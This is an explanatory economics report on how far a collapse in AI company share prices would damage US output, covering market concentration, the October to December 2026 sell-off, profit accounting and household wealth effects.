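# Would a collapse in AI company valuations seriously damage the US economy?

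## What a collapse is, and what would count as serious damage

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), or supply the chips and computing power for it, make up a large part of the value of the US stock market. Investors have paid high prices for their shares because they expect AI to earn very large profits. The industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, the buildings full of specialised computers that run AI models. In this report, a collapse means that AI companies' share prices fall by about half or more and stay that low for at least a year.

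How much such a fall would hurt the US economy is a separate question from how likely it is. Much of the public argument is about likelihood, and in particular whether AI is a bubble, meaning that prices have risen beyond anything future profits could justify. Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, asked two fellow economists, Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, whether it is. Bernstein called it "probably a bubble", and Krugman described himself as "surprisingly uncertain". The damage from a collapse would depend mainly on who owns the shares, who has lent against them, and what spending stops when prices fall.

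### The companies

AI developers build the models. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) that build most of the data centres. Chipmakers supply the processors. Nvidia is by far the most important, and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom are its main US rivals. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, are newer companies that borrow to buy AI chips, which they rent out.

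Households and businesses pay the developers, which rent computing power from hyperscalers and neoclouds, which in turn buy chips. Bad news at one end of this chain therefore quickly affects companies at the other. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how prices moved on 4 December after a newspaper reported that OpenAI's sales had fallen behind target. CoreWeave, which has OpenAI as a customer, lost 12% of its value, and Nebius and Iren each lost 11%. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, rose 4%.

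### Market value and output

A company's market capitalisation is its share price times its number of shares. Economists call such a quantity a stock, meaning an amount that exists at one moment. Gross domestic product (GDP) is a flow, an amount per month or year. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, defines GDP as the market value of what labour and property in the United States produce. Wages and earnings are also flows. Earnings are the profit a company has left over a period after costs, interest and tax.

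A rented house shows the difference between a loss of wealth and a loss of output. Suppose it would sell for $400,000 and brings in $20,000 of rent a year. If the sale price drops to $300,000, the owner is $100,000 poorer, but the tenant still has a home and still pays $20,000 a year, so the housing service counted in GDP has not changed.

Share prices can move a long way without any change in current profit because a share is a claim on all future profits. A standard textbook formula makes this plain. For a company that pays out all its profit, and whose profit should grow at a steady rate for ever:

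value = next year's profit ÷ (return that investors require − expected growth rate)

Suppose a company will earn $10 billion next year, and investors want a return of 8% a year and expect its profits to grow by 5% a year. The company is worth $10 billion ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about $333 billion, which is 33 times its earnings. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3%, its value drops by 40% to $10 billion ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $200 billion, even though next year's profit is still $10 billion. The same two-point downgrade would reduce the value of a company expected to grow by 1% a year by only about 22%. Shares with a high price-earnings ratio (price divided by yearly earnings per share) are vulnerable to such downgrades because so much of their price depends on profits far in the future.

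OpenAI is an extreme case. Its shares do not trade on an exchange, so its valuation comes from what investors agree to pay when it raises money. According to Deutscher, it has reportedly cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion.

Market value can fall by a trillion dollars without anyone destroying anything or stopping production, and no equal sum of cash leaves the economy. If a company has a billion shares and the latest one sells for $90 instead of $100, its market capitalisation falls by $10 billion, however few shares traded that day. Some of the value lost in a collapse would be profit that investors had expected in the 2030s, which was not yet part of GDP.

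### Three sizes of damage

Lost market value can still lead to lost output, which is usefully measured as the gap between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without the collapse. US GDP ran at an annual rate of $33.01 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a copy of the official series from the data service Equibles. Later revisions raise that figure only slightly. One per cent of GDP is about $330 billion a year, or a little under $1,000 per person.

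A slowdown is a gap of less than 1%, so an economy that would have grown by 2.5% in a year grows by between 1.5% and 2.5% instead. Some people lose work and many more fail to find it, but total output keeps rising.

An ordinary recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts more than a few months. Output normally grows by about 2% a year, so it has to drop further than that below its trend before GDP shrinks over a full year. In most US recessions since the Second World War, GDP has fallen by 3% or less from its peak, and unemployment has usually risen by two percentage points or more.

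In a financial crisis, lenders take such heavy losses that they stop lending to sound borrowers. The damage then reaches businesses that had nothing to do with the original losses, and recovery takes years. In the 2008 crisis, for example, GDP fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%.

On this scale, serious damage starts with a recession. The boundary is not sharp, because a gap of 1% to 2% would leave the economy barely growing and exposed to any further shock. A slowdown short of recession could also badly hurt the towns and trades that depend on data-centre construction.

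Economists disagree about how much damage an AI collapse would do. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) simulated the boom in reverse using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found a slowdown but "nothing resembling a recession", though he cautions that this is one model and not definitive. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026), reported that many people believe a large contraction in AI investment "could cripple economic growth" even if share prices deflate without a crash.

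### Four channels and two test cases

Losses could pass from the stock market to the wider economy in four main ways:

- Household spending: people who own shares feel poorer and spend less.
- Investment: AI companies and their suppliers find money harder to raise, and build fewer data centres.
- Profits and jobs: companies that sell to the AI industry earn less, hire less and pay less tax.
- Debt: borrowers who counted on AI revenue fail to repay, and their lenders cut back on other loans.

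The two cases below apply the same shock to each channel to compare their effects. For investment, both start from Furman's figure for spending on data centres and the computing and communications equipment inside them, roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP.

| | Smaller case | Larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in household stock wealth | $10 trillion | $20 trillion |
| The same, compared with one year's GDP | about 30% | about 60% |
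| Cut in data-centre investment | 10% | 50% |
| The same, in dollars a year | about $84 billion | about $420 billion |
| The same, as a share of GDP, before allowing for imports | about 0.25% | about 1.3% |

Neither case is a forecast. In the smaller one, shareholders lose heavily but the companies keep building almost as planned. In the larger one, both share prices and the building programme collapse. The wealth losses are much larger than the investment cuts, but households would reduce their yearly spending by only a small fraction of the wealth they lost. The investment cuts would reduce GDP directly, except for the part that would have been spent on imported equipment. Neither case includes losses from unpaid debts, which would add to the damage.

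### The sell-off of October to December 2026

AI shares have already fallen hard. The high point was 6 October 2026, when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, closed above 7,800 for the first time (Randall, 2026, *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*). The index had gained 23% since late March (Choe, 2026, *US stocks rise to a new record*). The rise was narrow. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies and depends less on technology, was still about 5% below its August peak that day (The Straits Times, 2026, *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings*).

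Several worries compounded over the next six weeks. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, lists doubts about whether AI spending could last, tighter credit, and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who left the company. Voters also backed local bans on new data centres in the November elections. On 19 November Anthropic sold its shares to the public in the largest such offering ever, which many investors had hoped would revive the market. The shares sold at $83, reached $115.10 on the first day and closed at $88.91 on the second.

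That second day, Friday 20 November, was the worst of the sell-off. Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index 5.3% and the S&P 500 3.7%. Since 6 October, Nvidia had fallen 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%.

Nvidia's part of this loss shows how a company's market value, which is a stock, can fall without a fall in its income, which is a flow. By Bomey's figures, Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value, equal to about 7.5% of a year's US GDP. Yet it had just reported strong earnings and raised its forecast for 2027 revenue.

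Stocks partly recovered the following week. Nvidia's board unexpectedly reinstated Huang, and on Monday 23 November the market had its best rally since April 2025. On Wednesday the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest Nasdaq companies, was down by as much as 4.7% in the morning but ended the day only 0.6% lower (Bomey, *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*, 2026). By Friday 27 November the S&P 500 had gained 5.6% on the week and stood at 7,297.49 (KSL, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). Even so, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008.

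AI shares fell again on Friday 4 December. Nvidia dropped 7.81% on a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, a day after senators had questioned Huang about chips that ended up in China. The sell-off deepened on news that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives closing prices of 7,297.07 for the S&P 500 (down 1.47%), 24,186.78 for the Nasdaq (down 2.37%) and 50,760.79 for the Dow (down 0.77%). That left the S&P 500 within half a point of its level a week earlier and 6% to 7% below its 6 October close.

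This is not yet a collapse by the definition above. Nvidia came close to losing half its value, but the sell-off is only two months old, and much of the market has held up. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that, an hour before the close on 4 December, more S&P 500 companies had risen than fallen.

### Why the growth figures do not settle the question

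While AI shares were falling, the news about the economy was good. On 25 November the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in real GDP, meaning GDP adjusted for inflation, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. The first estimate had been 3.4%, and growth in the second quarter was 2.2%. (An annual rate is what a quarter's growth would come to if it went on for a year. The economy actually grew by a little over 1% in the three months.)

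The third quarter ended on 30 September, six days before the market peaked, so its 4.3% growth came in the last months of the boom and doesn't show that the economy can withstand a fall in AI shares. The figure may also change, since the bureau's third estimate is due on 23 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). The bureau normally publishes its first figure for the fourth quarter, when the sell-off took place, in late January.

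Until then there are only estimates and a few monthly figures. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a "nowcast", a running estimate made from the data published so far, of 2.9% growth for the fourth quarter. That would be slower than the third quarter but still healthy. Consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, stalled in October even though incomes rose, and households saved 4.1% of their income, up from 3.6% in September, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. People do behave like this when they feel poorer, but also when prices are rising fast, as they were, and most of the fall in share prices came later, in November. Employers cut slightly more jobs than they added that month, but this is a single month's figure that later surveys may well revise.

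The larger difficulty is that the first few weeks after a collapse could be calm, and would look much the same, whether the eventual damage was going to be small or large. Households tend to adjust their spending to a change in wealth over several quarters, and may not adjust at all if they expect prices to bounce back, as some did in the last week of November. Companies that have signed contracts for chips and buildings keep paying for months after their shares fall.

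The strong growth also came partly from things that a collapse would threaten. Brown attributes the upward revision to AI construction, software investment and consumer spending. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), credits AI investment with a big contribution, though a smaller one after subtracting imported equipment. KSL's report adds that much of the growth in spending came from richer households, which own most of the shares.

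## How much of the stock market, of profits and of output AI companies account for

AI-related companies made up nearly half of the S&P 500's market value when share prices peaked in October 2026. They earn roughly a quarter of US corporate profits, and AI work itself supplies only about 1% of GDP. All three figures depend on which companies one counts and whether one includes all of their business or only the AI part.

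### Market value

To measure AI's share of the index, an analyst lists the AI-related companies, adds up their market capitalisations and divides by the total for all 500. Which companies to list is a matter of judgement. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) used a list from Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan, with 29 companies that work directly on AI, eight electricity utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Those 41 companies accounted for 48.68% of the index in mid-October. Bianco concedes that no such list is perfect.

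AI companies' share of the index depends on which companies are counted. JPMorgan counted only 30 AI-linked stocks, which made up about 44% of the index in December 2025 (Benzinga, 2025). Hoffman (2026), in *The $42 Trillion AI Economy*, included industrial suppliers and business-software firms, for a total of 218 companies that made up 62%. 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg analysis, put Nvidia alone at about 8% in early November, and Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together at about 15%. For comparison, the ten largest companies of any kind made up 41% in May (Fortune, 2026).

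| Companies counted | Date | Share of S&P 500 market value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla | November 2026 | about 23% | 凤凰网 |
| Ten largest of any kind | May 2026 | 41% | Fortune |
| 30 AI-linked companies | December 2025 | about 44% | Benzinga |
| 41 AI-related companies | October 2026 | 48.68% | Bianco |
| 218 companies with some AI business | July 2026 | 62% | Hoffman |

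The figures are from different dates, but going from 30 companies to 218 adds only 18 percentage points, or about a tenth of a point for each extra company. Including or leaving out a single giant matters more than including or leaving out a hundred small suppliers.

The sell-off has probably lowered the share a little. If AI stocks accounted for all of the index's fall between 6 October and 4 December, Bianco's 41 companies would now make up about 45% of the index. 财联社's *互联网泡沫+次贷危机”，AI若暴雷美国经济真伤不起？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report of 25 November, still described the share as close to half.

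Hoffman's figures imply that the whole index was worth about $68 trillion in July, and the 41 companies about $33 trillion. The companies' value is about equal to a year of US GDP, but that doesn't measure their share of output, because market value is the total price of their shares at one time and GDP is the value of what the country produces over a year.

### Profits

According to Fortune, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, most of which are AI-related, accounted for 41% of the index's value and 34% of its profits in May. Their share of profits has doubled since 1996. The gap between 34% and 41% means investors paid about a third more for each dollar of these companies' profits than for a dollar of profit elsewhere in the index. This premium is modest compared with the prices of the AI developers discussed below.

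The official measure of US corporate profits also covers private companies and smaller listed ones, which earn roughly a third of the total. By that measure, the ten largest companies earn a little under a quarter of all US corporate profits. The figure is rough because companies and government statisticians calculate profit by different rules.

Even a quarter overstates what AI earns, since the hyperscalers were very profitable before ChatGPT. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, and Alphabet gets most of its revenue the same way. Amazon's profits come from its shops, advertising and renting out ordinary computing and storage. Microsoft sells office software, Windows and cloud services to businesses that would need them with or without AI. These older businesses have hundreds of millions of customers and modest running costs, whereas every answer from an AI model uses expensive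 chips and electricity. Their earnings can't be fully separated from AI's, because AI also helps Meta and Alphabet choose which advertisements to show, and some customers rent ordinary cloud storage because they want to use AI alongside it.

S&P Global (2026) counts only the AI-exposed revenue of 58 companies, not everything they sell. If valuations collapsed, AI companies' older businesses would matter mainly as a source of continuing income. Meta's shares could halve while its advertising income carried on as before. Nvidia would have much less other income to rely on, because most of its profit comes from selling AI chips.

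### The AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have enormous valuations relative to their small revenues. In October, the average S&P 500 company traded at 18.7 times its expected yearly profit, according to a Korean report on figures from the Wall Street Journal and the data company FactSet (정, 2026, *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망*). To be worth its target of $1.25 trillion at that ratio, OpenAI would need to make about $67 billion a year in profit, more than its present sales of roughly $50 billion. The largest AI developers do not yet make a steady profit (凤凰网).

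Anthropic's valuation has swung widely within weeks. In late October, according to the same report, prospective investors told the banks running its share sale that a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion would be reasonable. The listing price of $83 a share valued it at close to $1 trillion. The shares later dipped below that price, then recovered to more than $102 by 30 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Halftime Report* (2026). At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion.

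None of the counts in the table includes OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI has not yet listed, though it has filed confidentially and hopes to list as early as 2027, and Anthropic listed after the analysts made their counts. Adding them would change little, because together they are worth somewhat over $2 trillion, or about 3% of the value of the S&P 500. If both became worthless, the direct loss to shareholders would be smaller than the $2.5 trillion fall in Nvidia's market value between 6 October and 20 November. The two companies matter more as customers, because much of what chipmakers and cloud companies expect to earn depends on orders from these two.

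SpaceX is harder to classify because it owns the AI developer xAI but also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. It was worth $1.8 trillion when it listed earlier in 2026, so counting all of it as an AI company would add nearly as much value as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Paper gains on stakes in developers

Amazon and Alphabet both own part of Anthropic, and rises in its value have added to their reported profits. If a company buys a stake in an AI developer for $5 billion, and other investors later buy new shares in the developer at three times the price the company paid, the company revalues its stake at $15 billion under US accounting rules. It reports the $10 billion gain as "other income", which is part of its net profit, even though it has sold nothing and received no cash.

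Gains on stakes in AI companies can add a lot to the profits of the companies that hold them. Amazon reported a net profit of $21.2 billion for the third quarter of 2025, including a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic. After tax at ordinary rates, the gain made up about a third of the quarter's profit. About a quarter of Alphabet's $35 billion net profit for the same quarter came from revaluing its holdings in other companies, mostly private ones, including Anthropic. At the time, private investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, less than a fifth of its value when it listed.

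The effect on the whole index is big enough that Goldman Sachs separated "other income" from the rest of S&P 500 earnings growth, in a chart that J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026) reproduced in September. The separation is useful because, when paper gains are counted, AI's share of profits partly reflects its share of market value. When valuations rise, reported profits rise too, so the shares look cheaper relative to earnings than they otherwise would.

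A fall in an AI developer's value would also reduce the reported profits of companies that own stakes in it. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, its owners can no longer wait for a new funding round to revalue their stakes. A company with a 10% stake in a developer worth $1 trillion would have to report a loss of $50 billion if the developer's share price halved. That loss could eliminate the company's reported profit for a quarter even if its shops, advertising and cloud services earned as much as before. GDP and the official measure of corporate profits exclude such gains and losses because they don't come from producing anything.

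### Output

A company's contribution to GDP is its value added, which is the value of what it sells minus what it buys from other businesses to produce it. Suppose an AI developer sells $10 billion of subscriptions to households and pays a cloud company $7 billion for computing power, and the cloud company pays an electricity company $1 billion. The three companies' revenues add up to $18 billion. Their value added is $3 billion for the developer, $6 billion for the cloud company and, if the electricity company buys nothing from other businesses, $1 billion for the electricity company. The total value added is $10 billion, the same amount the households spent.

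Comparing AI companies' revenue with GDP counts the same dollars several times, and much of that revenue comes from customers and factories abroad. There is no official figure for AI's value added. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), explains that the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Researchers have to estimate it by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting imports.

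None of these figures measures AI investment precisely. Spending on computers includes ordinary office machines. Hyperscalers' reported investment includes warehouses and other non-AI spending, but omits data centres they rent rather than build. One remedy is to project the pre-2023 trend and count any spending above it as AI spending, though Soto and colleagues warn that this becomes less reliable over time because other changes also affect the figures.

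AI work in a narrow sense accounts for roughly 1% of US GDP. Data-centre investment is about 2.5% of GDP, but Furman assumes that three-quarters of the recent increase in this spending goes on imports. If the same share of all data-centre investment goes on imports, the part produced in the United States is about 0.6% of GDP. OpenAI's entire revenue would add at most 0.15%, and other developers' sales would add to that.

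Counting whole companies gives a larger figure. Corporate profits have recently been about an eighth of GDP, so the ten largest companies' share of those profits equals about 3% of GDP. That figure leaves out wages and depreciation, which are also part of the companies' value added, but it includes some profit from work abroad, and most of the profit comes from businesses other than AI.

### Shares of growth

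The most widely quoted figures on AI's weight in the stock market measure its share of growth. JPMorgan calculated in autumn 2025 that, since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, AI-related companies had accounted for 75% of the S&P 500's returns, 80% of its earnings growth and 90% of its growth in capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch* gives the price rises behind the calculation: 181% for 29 companies directly in AI, 138% for capital-equipment makers, 65% for utilities, and 25% for the index without them.

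EconoFact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* (2026) concludes that they have, but notes that the exact contribution is hard to determine. One reason is that nobody knows how Alphabet or Microsoft shares would have done without AI. JPMorgan's method attributes each company's entire gain to the AI group.

In the bank's update of 7 October 2026, 42 AI stocks account for 67% of the index's returns, 58% of its earnings growth and 81% of its growth in capex and research spending. Mon Guide Finance's *Wall Street : 42 valeurs d’IA portent les deux tiers de la hausse* (2026), a French report on the update, gives January 2024 as the start of the period. The new figures cover a different period and add research to capex, so the lower percentages do not show that AI's share has shrunk.

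*Eye on the Market Outlook 2026* (Cembalest, 2026) credits 42 companies with between 65% and 75% of the index's "earnings, profits and capital spending" since late 2022. JPMorgan's original calculation was of their share of the increase, not of the total. AdvisorAnalyst's *'Smothering Heights'* (2026) quotes the same outlook with "returns" in place of "earnings". Either version could be misread to mean that AI companies earn two-thirds or more of all profits, which does not fit with Fortune's figure of 34% for the ten largest.

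A group's share of growth can differ greatly from its share of the total. If AI companies' profit doubles from $30 to $60 while everyone else's rises from $70 to $80, AI companies account for $30 of the $40 increase, or 75%, but only $60 of the new $140 total, or 43%. Likewise, JPMorgan estimates that spending on computers and software accounted for a third of recent GDP growth, but this spending is still a small part of GDP.

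Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of all US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half, which implies that their share of total market value grew from about a seventh to about a quarter. According to a Bloomberg analysis reported by 凤凰网, ten AI-related companies account for over half of the nearly $32 trillion that the S&P 500 gained up to 3 November. This share is higher than Furman's because the analysis includes three more companies and excludes the smaller ones outside the index.

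How much AI companies appear to have contributed to profit growth in the third quarter of 2026 depends on which companies are counted. *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in October FactSet estimated that S&P 500 earnings had grown by 29% in a year, or by 20% without the chipmakers Nvidia and Micron. Yet earnings at the 493 companies outside the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), a group that includes Micron, grew by 27.7%, which makes the growth look widespread.

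Much of this is due to Micron, which makes memory chips for AI systems but is not one of the seven. Its profit rose more than tenfold. Another data company, LSEG, attributed 5.79 percentage points of its 30.7% growth estimate to Micron alone, according to EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026). The same caution applies to analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts of 30.6% growth for the 493 and 23.6% for the seven, reported in EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500's Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026).

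The ten companies that contributed most to the increase in profits supplied two-thirds of it, and everyone else's profits grew by 10%. But not all ten are AI companies. Exxon Mobil and Chevron were among them because the war with Iran had raised oil prices. Boeing and the telecoms company EchoStar ranked high partly because they had taken large losses a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *These surprising stocks could be some of the biggest drivers* (2026). Meta's growth also looked better for that reason.

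Since January 2024, technology shares in the S&P 500 have risen because analysts expect higher profits, while the price investors pay per dollar of expected profit has fallen, according to JPMorgan's October analysis. This is more reassuring than a mania in which prices rise and profits do not, but it means the risk lies in the profit forecasts. If the expected profits depend on a building boom that stops, shares priced at 18.7 times those profits were more expensive than they looked.

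### Two arguments from the shares

People who expect little damage from a collapse can point to AI's small share of output. If the US-made part of data-centre investment is about 0.6% of GDP, stopping all of it would reduce GDP by less than it grows in a normal year. Companies outside the ten biggest contributors were still increasing their profits by 10% a year. According to 财联社, Furman calculates that even a 30% fall in technology valuations together with a complete halt to data-centre building would not cause a recession without some other shock.

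Furman's result rests on a model of how households and companies respond, which is a better basis than AI companies' share of output because the collapse of a small industry can do great damage. Home building was less than 7% of US GDP at its peak in the mid-2000s, and its collapse led to the worst recession since the 1930s because households and banks had borrowed so much against houses. A shareholder who loses $100,000 on Nvidia is also likely to cut spending by the same amount whether Nvidia produces 1% of GDP or 10%.

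Others draw the opposite conclusion from AI's large share of the market. Axios' *What the stock market needs from the AI trade in 2026* (2026) says that if investors are wrong about AI, "the entire stock market is at risk", because nearly half its value is in companies tied to the technology. On Bianco's chart, this concentration is greater than at the peak of any earlier boom except that of the nineteenth-century railways. Index funds hold companies in proportion to their value, so they expose savers who never chose to bet on AI. A Bloomberg review of more than 70 pension funds, reported by 凤凰网, found that about 44% of their stock holdings were in technology.

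Concentration makes the S&P 500 fragile, but its other stocks need not fall when AI stocks do. If AI shares halved and the rest stayed where they were, the index would lose about a quarter of its value. Bianco finds that AI stocks and the others have lately had a slight tendency to move in opposite directions. Many of the others had little excess value left to lose. On 25 September, nearly 60% of the index's companies were more than 20% below their own highs, even though the index was within 1% of its record, according to Mon Guide Finance. In a panic, however, the other stocks may fall too, because investors who need cash sell whatever they can.

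The damage from a collapse would also depend on which companies the value is concentrated in. In *AI-conscious asset allocation*, Cembalest, Gross and colleagues point out that large, profitable companies with strong finances are paying for much of the AI boom. These companies can survive losses that would have bankrupted the railway or telecoms builders of earlier booms. Cembalest and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, these companies may keep building long after the returns stop justifying it, which would leave more to write off later.

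Both arguments rest on measures of exposure alone. The $33 trillion in AI shares is the amount at risk, but the loss of output also depends on how far prices fall, who owns the shares and how the owners respond. Suppose AI shares halve, and US households bear $12 trillion of the roughly $16 trillion loss. If they cut their yearly spending by one cent for each dollar lost, spending falls by $120 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP, which is a slowdown. If they cut it by four cents, spending falls by $480 billion, or about 1.5% of GDP, which could leave the economy close to recession even though AI's share of the market is the same.

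## How falling share prices would reduce household spending

For each dollar that households lose on shares, they cut their yearly spending by only a few cents. US households own so many shares, however, that a collapse could still take more than 1% off GDP. Economists call this response the wealth effect, and the basic calculation is short:

change in yearly spending = marginal propensity to consume × change in household stock wealth

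The marginal propensity to consume out of wealth is how much yearly spending changes, in cents, when wealth changes by one dollar. At 2.7 cents, a figure in the middle of the published range, the $10 trillion loss in the smaller case reduces spending by $270 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP. The $20 trillion loss in the larger case reduces it by $540 billion, or 1.6%. Spending stays lower for as long as wealth does, but it doesn't drop by the same amount again each year. Growth therefore slows while households adjust, then resumes from a lower level.

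The formula counts only the losses of US households. Foreigners had $18 trillion invested in American shares in late 2025, according to The Economist's *If the AI bubble bursts, an unusual recession could follow*. A Norwegian saver who loses money on Nvidia mostly cuts back in Norway, which affects US GDP only through slightly lower exports. Estimates that start from the whole stock market are therefore too high. In his newsletter econjared, for example, Jared Bernstein multiplied a $15 trillion rise in the value of the S&P 500 by 3.5 cents per dollar to get a spending boost of over $500 billion, even though part of that $15 trillion belonged to foreigners.

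### Why households react, and how fast

People who own shares count them towards what they can afford to spend over a lifetime, even if they don't plan to sell. Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a study for the French central bank, add that wealthier households can borrow more easily and feel less need to save for emergencies. These effects reverse when share prices fall. Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, likewise says in Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) that people feel less compelled to save when they feel wealthier, and that a slump would make them more cautious.

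Other households spend directly from their investments. A retired couple with $1 million in shares who withdraw 4% a year have $40,000 to live on. If their shares fall by 30% and they still withdraw 4%, they have $28,000. The share of people withdrawing more from investment accounts than they put in has doubled since 2019, according to JPMorgan Chase data on more than 20 million bank accounts reported in *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026). Better-off people aged 65 and over are leading the rise, but withdrawals have increased in every age and income group.

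Households cut their annual spending by only a few cents for each dollar they lose because they spread the loss over many years. Someone who loses $30,000 and expects to live another 30 years can absorb the loss by spending $1,000 less a year, or 3.3 cents per dollar lost, ignoring interest. People who plan to leave their shares to their children may cut back less, while people who were about to sell shares to buy a boat may cut back more.

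Households also take time to react. Bernstein warns that the effect is spread over several years, and the best study of local economies, described below, measures it two years after share prices change. If half of the adjustment came in the first year, the larger case at 2.7 cents would reduce growth by about 0.8 percentage points that year, with the rest of the effect coming later. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, thinks the delay may be getting shorter. Its economist Bernard Yaros told Fortune (2025) that digital media make consumer confidence respond faster to market news.

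After a crash, people still buy groceries and pay the electricity bill, but they cut back on holidays, restaurant meals and new cars. Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) finds that such discretionary spending is more sensitive to wealth than spending on essentials.

### How economists estimate the propensity

The wealth effect is hard to measure because optimism about the economy often raises both share prices and spending. If a promising new technology leads workers to expect higher wages, they may spend more whether or not they own shares. A simple comparison of the stock market with national spending would count that extra spending as a wealth effect.

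Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, avoided this problem by comparing US counties. They estimated each county's stock wealth from the dividends its residents reported on their tax returns. When the national market rises, a county whose residents own many shares gains more than one whose residents own few, even if the local economies are otherwise similar. The researchers then compared how jobs and pay changed in the two kinds of county.

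"Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy" compares businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants and shops, with businesses that sell mainly to the rest of the country or the world, such as factories. After the market rose, local-service businesses in counties whose residents owned a lot of stock hired more people and paid out more in wages, while employment at the factories didn't change. This is strong evidence for a wealth effect, in which people spend more because their shares are worth more. If these counties had been doing better for some other reason, their factories would probably have hired more people too.

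Chodorow-Reich and colleagues used a model of how local spending creates local work to estimate from these results that households spend 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. They also calculated that a 20% rise in share prices increases the country's total wage bill by at least 1.7% and total hours worked by at least 0.7% within two years, unless the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response. A fall should have roughly the opposite effect, but they did not test crashes separately, and their data come from before the AI boom.

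Bigot and Espic used national figures instead. They modelled consumption growth from 1990 to 2019 using changes in income, government benefits, credit, unemployment and the S&P 500. They also assumed that consumption tends to return to a long-run relationship with income and wealth. In their model, rising household wealth accounts for about half of the 2.1% growth in consumption in 2025. Krishna Guha, an economist at the investment bank Evercore ISI, also puts the share at half, according to Peck and Phillips, and thinks the economy is now more vulnerable than usual to a falling market.

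The figure of 2.7 cents comes from Menzie Chinn's reading of this study in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). Bigot and Espic's article gives no figure in cents, but 2.7 cents fits their result. Half of 2025's consumption growth was worth roughly $220 billion, which would require a wealth gain of about $8 trillion at 2.7 cents per dollar. Households owned about $51 trillion of shares in 2025, and the S&P 500 rose by about 16% that year, which also implies a gain of about $8 trillion.

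Josh Bivens gives a lower figure, 2 cents for each dollar of lost wealth, in the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, and describes it as the standard estimate for shares. He considered a fall of about a quarter in the market's price-earnings ratio, measured over a long run of past earnings. Households would lose $10 trillion and spend about $200 billion a year less, which was 0.65% of GDP at the time. Bivens calls this a heavy drag on growth but doubts that it would push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

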